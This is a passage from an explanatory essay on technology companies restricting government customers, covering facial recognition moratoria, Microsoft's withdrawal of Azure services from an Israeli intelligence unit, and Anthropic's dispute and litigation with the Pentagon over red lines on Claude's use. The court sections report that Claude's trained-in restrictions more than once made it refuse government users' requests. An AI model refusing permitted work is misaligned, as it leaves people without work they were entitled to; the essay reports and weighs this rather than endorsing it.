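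IBM denied breaking its word. It told Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, that it still sold no general-purpose facial recognition, and that the British platform could not take in video and so could not pick faces out of a crowd. That is a real limit, but the platform performs one-to-many searches, and in September 2020 IBM had described such systems as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. Its defence depends on the words "general purpose", which in 2020 seemed to cover the whole business but left room for a custom system built for a government.

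Amazon's moratorium has lasted, though its scope is unclear. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition in a project called Tyr, to find images containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". Amazon told FedScoop that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that Rekognition has many features that do not compare faces. Neither Amazon nor the department said whether the FBI could use the face-comparison features. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement, which the company denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

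The service terms of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, still contained the moratorium in May 2026. It applies to face comparison by "police departments" in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The same terms set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. These agencies must publicly disclose the use, for example, and a trained person must examine the evidence before acting on an identification. The rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency. The FBI fits the definition of a law enforcement agency, but the moratorium leaves unclear whether it counts as a police department. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future complained to FedScoop that companies "can decide the barriers of what their word means".

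Microsoft has added restrictions over time. It began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition (Microsoft, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). In May 2024 it made explicit that US police could not use its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models, for facial recognition either (Biometric Update, *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*). Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its face service still bars state and local police in the United States from using it. The note also bars law enforcement worldwide from using live facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

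That worldwide rule seems to exclude an app like Mobile Fortify, even though the ban on US police does not name federal agents. Microsoft's code of conduct also prohibits customers from building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, which is Clearview's method. But Microsoft still allows some government uses, including identifying a suspect police have already caught, finding missing people and responding to life-threatening emergencies.

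### Did the pause produce laws?

Amazon and Microsoft both presented their decisions as a way to get Congress to act. Democrats already had a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of facial recognition and banned it on police body cameras, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. The title of The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) suggests that some observers expected the companies to hasten such rules. The House passed the bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never did. Six years after Smith's announcement, Microsoft's ban was still in force because the law the company was waiting for did not exist.

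A supplier's promise to resume sales once there is a law puts pressure on customers only if they want the supplier back. Police departments could buy from NEC or Clearview in the meantime, so they didn't need to lobby for regulation to regain access to Microsoft's product.

Cities and states did more. San Francisco had banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Washington State passed a law regulating government use in March 2020, both before the moratoria. Microsoft had supported the Washington law, and the senator who sponsored it worked for the company, so Microsoft's lobbying is more clearly linked to legislation than its refusal to sell is. Boston passed a ban two weeks after the companies' announcements. Vermont, New Orleans and Portland, Oregon, followed later in 2020, and Virginia and Maine passed strict statewide limits in 2021.

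Lawmakers soon loosened several of these laws. Vermont made an exception in 2021 for investigations of child sexual exploitation. In 2022 New Orleans let its police use facial recognition for violent crimes, and Virginia replaced its near-ban with a list of permitted uses. Supporters of police use can fairly point out that elected representatives made these decisions after considering the technology specifically, which is not true of any vendor's policy.

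The sequence of events does not show that the companies brought about the laws passed after June 2020. The same protests and many of the same campaigners were pressing companies and legislators at once, so each group could have acted without influencing the other. Better evidence would be legislators citing the moratoria in hearings or changing their votes because of them. The influence of the error-rate research on the laws is clearer. Virginia's 2022 law requires police to use software that scores at least 98% for accuracy across demographic groups in NIST's tests. Specialist vendors can meet that standard, so police can comply without IBM, Amazon or Microsoft returning to the market.

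## Microsoft and Israeli military surveillance

When Microsoft promised in 2020 not to sell facial recognition to US police, it had no such customers. In September 2025, by contrast, it switched off services that a unit of the Israeli military was already using, while keeping the rest of its business with Israel's Ministry of Defense. This was the first time a major US technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel over the war, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* (2025).

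### What the journalists reported

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked Microsoft documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

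The unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Its commander from 2021, Yossi Sariel, wanted much wider coverage, which an officer who served under him described as "tracking everyone, all the time". The army did not have enough storage. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The company's engineers then worked with the unit to build it a separate area within Azure, where it could store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

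By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, and servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so some of this data may have belonged to units other than Unit 8200. The Guardian later reported that up to 8,000 terabytes had been in the Dutch data centre, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*.

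Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it would "find the excuse" in the recordings. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Sariel's interest in it dated from 2015, when Palestinians unknown to the security services carried out a wave of stabbings that watching known suspects would not have stopped. The army said it complies with international law. It also said Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft then found.

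### Two reviews and a partial withdrawal

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, which together included interviews with dozens of employees. The company had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

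Nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review because the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations". The first review had mainly addressed whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza. The new allegation was that a specific unit was storing a certain kind of data. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, even if no one can link it to a death.

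On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) mentions the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services by Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD). Microsoft had therefore disabled "specified IMOD subscriptions and their services", including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith called the customer "a unit" within the ministry without naming Unit 8200, and he did not list the subscriptions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the unit's use of Azure ended.

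Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. In June 2026 the company was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including translation, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Translation is sensitive because the same service can translate a public notice or a private phone call. The unit had reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

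### What a cloud provider can know

Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers listened to the recordings. Smith wrote that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation, so the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer used, where it was, and which AI services the customer ran, but they do not directly show what the stored files contain.

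Microsoft has a good reason for this policy. Hospitals, banks and governments would hesitate to store files with a provider that opened them whenever a newspaper alleged wrongdoing. Microsoft can see even less outside its own cloud. It said in May that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Privacy does not fully explain why Microsoft missed the problem in May, because the storage records that supported its decision and the documents leaked to the Guardian were Microsoft's own. The journalists probably helped most by explaining what the storage was for, which gave the reviewers something specific to check.

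Some people at Microsoft may have known more than its headquarters did. An intelligence source told the reporters that the unit had informed executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that its servers were full and that the files were audio. The source added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Some engineers on the project were veterans of Unit 8200. Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting.

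According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, headquarters later sent a team to Israel to investigate, among other things, a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. An employee with a clearance may learn what a customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters.

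A supplier that will not read a customer's files can still ask the customer to explain how it uses the service. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the facts, but the supplier first needs a reason to suspect a violation.

### What made Microsoft act

Microsoft employees founded the campaign No Azure for Apartheid in 2024 to oppose the company's contracts with Israel, according to The National (2026). In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual developer conference. Protesters also disrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary event. In August protesters got into Smith's office, and Microsoft then fired two employees. By late September it had fired five people in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft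 moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

In July 2025, a group of 60 investors also asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. Their shares were worth $80 million, a tiny stake in a company worth more than $3 trillion. Shareholders raised the subject again at the annual meeting in December, but by then Microsoft had already withdrawn the services.

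The timing suggests that the Guardian's article prompted Microsoft to act. A year of protest had led to a review that cleared the company, and Microsoft announced no change in response to the investors' letter. It ordered a new review within nine days of the article and disabled the services within 50. A protest at its headquarters on 19 August, shown in a photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2025), took place after Microsoft had announced the second review, so the protest cannot have prompted that review. It may have made it harder for the company to end the review quietly.

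Employees may have influenced the outcome more than this sequence suggests. The reporters' sources included people at Microsoft, though there is no public evidence that the people who leaked documents belonged to the campaign. If staff helped expose the project, they brought about a change within seven weeks that a year of open protest had not.

Microsoft also had a legal motive. The recordings were in the European Union, and Israel's own Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German supply-chain laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes the issue as a business problem as well as an ideological one, because secret violations of Microsoft's terms expose the company to lawsuits and fines in Europe. The article made the legal risk and the ethical objection public on the same day, so the timing cannot show which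 mattered more to Microsoft.

### Where the recordings went

The recordings had probably left Microsoft's servers before the company acted. According to JNS, Unit 8200 quickly moved them out of the Netherlands after the first article, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. JNS adds that neither Amazon nor the army responded to requests for comment. Microsoft's summary refers to public reports that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competing cloud platform. If these reports are right, the unit had several weeks to move the data during Microsoft's review, and the storage was already empty when Microsoft closed it. An immediate suspension might have prevented the move, but Microsoft would have had to cut off a military customer based on a newspaper article.

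The army said that it had anticipated the decision and that Unit 8200 had backed up its data, which prevented any damage to security, according to All Israel News. Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reports that more than two months earlier, a senior officer answered "Of course" when asked whether the army was prepared for American technology companies to stop supplying it. The army would have reason to deny any damage, since admitting it would encourage other suppliers to cut it off too, but the reported transfer makes the denial plausible.

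An article from the Israel Democracy Institute takes the decision more seriously, warning that Israel's intelligence could "go dark not by enemy jammers but by a corporate compliance team". This is compatible with the army's account, since the unit had weeks of warning in 2025 and a sudden suspension of a system in daily use could do much more harm. The argument for deferring to elected governments is weaker here than in the American cases because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whose calls the unit recorded, cannot vote in Israeli elections, although Microsoft is not accountable to them either.

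### What came out in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company in May 2026. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised the subsidiary's growth under him and presented his departure as a career move. Globes reported that he left after the inquiry into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, which had extended to units other than Unit 8200, and that several managers responsible for governance had also left.

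Just before the news of his departure, digital rights groups including EFF asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation. The summary it released in June was a few pages long, left the September 2025 findings unchanged, and did not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft promised a more effective human rights review before it signs national security contracts, and further reviews when circumstances change. It had also opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. The channel could bring concerns to headquarters before they reach a newspaper, if employees trust it after watching colleagues lose their jobs over the protests.

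Internal records continued to leak. On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. The groups say internal records from a whistleblower show that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's security and authentication, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

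### Influence, displacement and reputation

The case for a narrow withdrawal is that the supplier can keep monitoring the customer and arguing with it. Microsoft went on to examine other military units, which it would have had little reason or opportunity to do after a full exit. But there is no report that the army has recorded fewer calls or changed how it uses them, which is the kind of influence that would matter to the people under surveillance.

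Microsoft's leverage is also shrinking. According to Globes' estimates, by May 2026 defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. The ministry has been slow to give up Office and Windows, so Microsoft could still inconvenience it by withdrawing them, but the company has shown no sign of using them to bargain over surveillance.

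The evidence for displacement is stronger, although nobody has confirmed where the recordings are now. The move may have made future restraint less likely. Amazon and Google built data centres in Israel under the government's Nimbus cloud contract, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators, and the contract reportedly makes it hard for them to suspend service. If the recordings went to one of those centres, they are now further from the reach of European courts and held by a supplier that is less free to cut off service.

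Critics also suspect that Microsoft gave up just enough to protect its reputation. Hossam Nasr, a former employee, called the decision "a significant and unprecedented win" but far too limited, according to SC Media. If Microsoft was trying to protect its reputation, the results have been poor. Amnesty International welcomed the decision but wanted concrete measures to follow. A year after the headquarters protest, the protest's organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

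Microsoft's image in Israel was at a low by August 2026, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). Government bodies were moving their systems to Amazon and Google, and the Finance Ministry had decided to replace Microsoft Office with Google's equivalent. Microsoft would have lost some of that business anyway, because it failed to win the Nimbus contract in 2021.

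## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Microsoft acted after it found evidence that a customer had broken its terms of service, but Anthropic never accused the Pentagon of doing so. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the future terms for using Claude, and the Pentagon ended the relationship when they failed to reach an agreement.

### Claude's position before the dispute

By July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's models were the most deeply integrated into the military's systems. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's summary of the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov,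 a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and for a time Claude was the only large language model the Pentagon could use on classified networks.

The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself.

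Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and had to trust the Pentagon to keep its promises. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on a Pentagon system. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

### The negotiation

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its staff. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, then exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

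The emails became public at the end of June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits. In *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, Constantin (2026) concludes from them that the dispute was over whether an AI company may bar the military from particular uses of its models, not over access to Claude.

Amodei gave a different reason for each red line. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic did not think Claude could do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. Better models might one day resolve the objection to weapons, but resolving the one to surveillance would take new law. In January he told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail,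 "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. On 9 January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Giving way to Anthropic would have required an exception to this new department-wide rule, and other suppliers could then have asked for one too.

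Michael later cited two incidents as evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. According to him, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could have an exception to a red line if it called Anthropic in real time to ask for one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to an officer during an operation it would look like a veto. Lin found no other evidence that the company had sought an approval role.

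In the other incident, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Nobody has established whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the task. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

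Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The private emails stayed polite, though both men complained in them about the noise in the press.

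### The deadline and the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

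Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Although the government was calling Anthropic a security risk, the same announcement required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

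The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Michael wrote that during the negotiation Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" problem to an "unacceptable national security threat". He cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law, the approval role he believed it wanted, its questioning of the operation and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft, writing "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

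### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, unlike vendors, answer to voters. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". The argument does not depend on what one thinks of Anthropic's red lines. If every supplier could set its own, the military would have to fight under many different corporate policies, and people who approve of Anthropic's limits might strongly dislike another company's.

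Another argument is practical and concerns who interprets the limits. A phrase like "mass surveillance" has unclear boundaries, and during an operation someone has to decide quickly whether a given use counts. If the vendor decides, it has a veto over the operation, even if it never wanted one, whereas a limit that the Pentagon interprets restrains it only as much as it chooses. As Michael describes it, Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by phone would have left the decision to Anthropic.

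Michael also said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to depend on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any model might fall behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it applies equally to a supplier with no red lines, so it can't justify designating Anthropic.

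Anthropic says it never tried to command anything. Amodei said that the company had not objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology case by case. It had set two general terms in advance, and the Pentagon had accepted them for as long as it had used Claude. The Pentagon could still do whatever the law allowed with another company's product. Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic on surveillance, arguing in ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the brief filed with it that the law is inadequate when AI can analyse very large sets of data. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a European company that refused such a use would also have to rely on its contract.

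The democratic argument is more convincing as a reason why the Pentagon did not have to accept Anthropic's terms than as a reason why Anthropic had to accept the Pentagon's. Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply the military. Hegseth threatened to use it but blacklisted Anthropic instead. The rule he wanted Anthropic to accept came from his own memorandum, not a statute. It had some democratic authority because an elected president had appointed him, but Congress had not voted on whether AI should run lethal weapons or search through Americans' data in bulk.

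Anthropic's answer also has a weakness, because the claim that the Pentagon could go elsewhere was not quite true in early 2026. When only one model runs on classified networks, its maker's refusal works much like a veto, at least until a rival is ready. If one of several suppliers refuses, the customer can turn to another. The Pentagon's complaint was therefore strongest while the department depended on Claude, and it weakened with each supplier the department added.

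### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that they are separate legal authorities. The company had to challenge the designations in different courts, so on 9 March it sued in federal court in San Francisco and petitioned the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
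|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage information technology, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Where a company can challenge it | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

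Lin, the judge in San Francisco, ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Lin (2026) specified that the department did not have to use Claude and could move to other providers by lawful means.

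Government lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's announcement by then. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation did not even stop them from writing military software with it under a general licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Michael called the injunction "a disgrace". He also said the administration still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*.

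On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They put the case on a fast schedule but did not decide whether the designation was lawful. Although Anthropic had won in San Francisco, this second designation stayed in force, so military contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained.

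Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic might have a backdoor into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Lin did not believe this was the real reason. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, Michael had thought a deal was close the day after the designation, and the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

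She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. For example, the law allows a designation only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed which measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic lost only some claims against individual agencies and its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

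The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured more regulation of AI.

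Much depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies bad intent because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage. The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good motives or bad, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and predicts uncertainty for every technology company that sells to the military. CCIA, a trade association, had backed Anthropic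 in court, but its prediction follows fairly directly from the majority's definition.

Politics may not fully explain the split. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The difference in wording between "an adversary" and "any person" also gave the government a better case under the second law.

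The two courts also differed on the facts, though less than it may seem. Lin was right that Anthropic cannot switch Claude off inside a classified network, but Katsas was right that Anthropic shapes a model's behaviour before delivery, so a deployed model might still refuse a task. How serious that is depends on testing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every Claude model before they approve it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why these tests would miss a hidden problem. She also traced the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

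On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

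The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Until a higher court settles the matter, one designation is void and the other keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

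### Moving the military off Claude

The refusal itself did not interrupt the military's work. Anthropic withdrew nothing, and the Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared replacements. Claude was running in the Maven targeting system when the war with Iran began. Civilian agencies, which had no part in the dispute, moved away from Claude more abruptly. The personnel office blocked it immediately, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the health department told staff on 2 March to identify what depended on it and find alternatives.

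On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". The 180-day deadline that the chief information officer set in March had passed on 1 September, so the migration was slightly late. In mid-October, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) still gave the September figure, and it is unclear when the remaining 10% moved.

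The replacements included OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. According to Michael, soldiers who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations and recommended against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, and he gave no test results. Another official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. That difference may not come from the models alone, since the official also complained that GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to email. Neither remark shows whether the military's AI got better or worse at classified work after it replaced Claude.

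Parts of the government continued to deal with Anthropic. In April senior White House officials discussed Mythos, the company's newest model, with Amodei, and news reports cited by Lin said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon. The reports don't establish that it had a formal exemption from the ban, but if they are accurate, one part of the department was adopting Mythos while the rest was under orders to remove Anthropic's products. The government had a reason to want Mythos in particular for cybersecurity, where the model had attracted interest, whereas it found ChatGPT and Grok acceptable for the work on Maven.

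### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the court that if the full set of measures stood, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

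The revenue estimate was a forecast that assumed both Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors would take full effect, but Lin blocked both within a month. Anthropic also had good reason to describe the damage as severe, because it was seeking an injunction. In September it was still saying that the designation had cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation ahead of its stock market listing, according to a Reuters report carried by C4ISRNet. It is not known how much business Anthropic actually lost, or how much of the loss was offset by new business, such as the sign-ups Claude gained during the dispute.

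Other companies were harmed too. Trade associations told Lin that contractors had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to rebuild products containing work done with Claude. These losses affect future refusals more than Anthropic's own do. A contractor that has had to remove a supplier's model at short notice may prefer a supplier unlikely to quarrel with the Pentagon, even if it sympathises with the one that did.

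### Exit, voice or expulsion

"Expulsion" describes the outcome of Anthropic's refusal better than "exit". Anthropic used voice, first in private and then in public, to defend limits that the Pentagon had already accepted. It did not end the relationship, and it was still exchanging drafts five days after Trump's order. The Pentagon responded by throwing it out and trying to stop others from dealing with it. The refusal could still be called a form of exit, because Anthropic knew from 24 February that it would probably lose the customer and chose that over giving up its red lines. It had also offered to help the Pentagon leave.

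Anthropic also had less power to exit than Microsoft. Microsoft ran the servers that held the Israeli recordings and could disable them. Anthropic could have refused to provide new models, but those already on the Pentagon's networks would have kept working. The government's fear that the company might "pull the plug" therefore fits an expired contract or a withheld new model much better than a sudden shutdown in battle.

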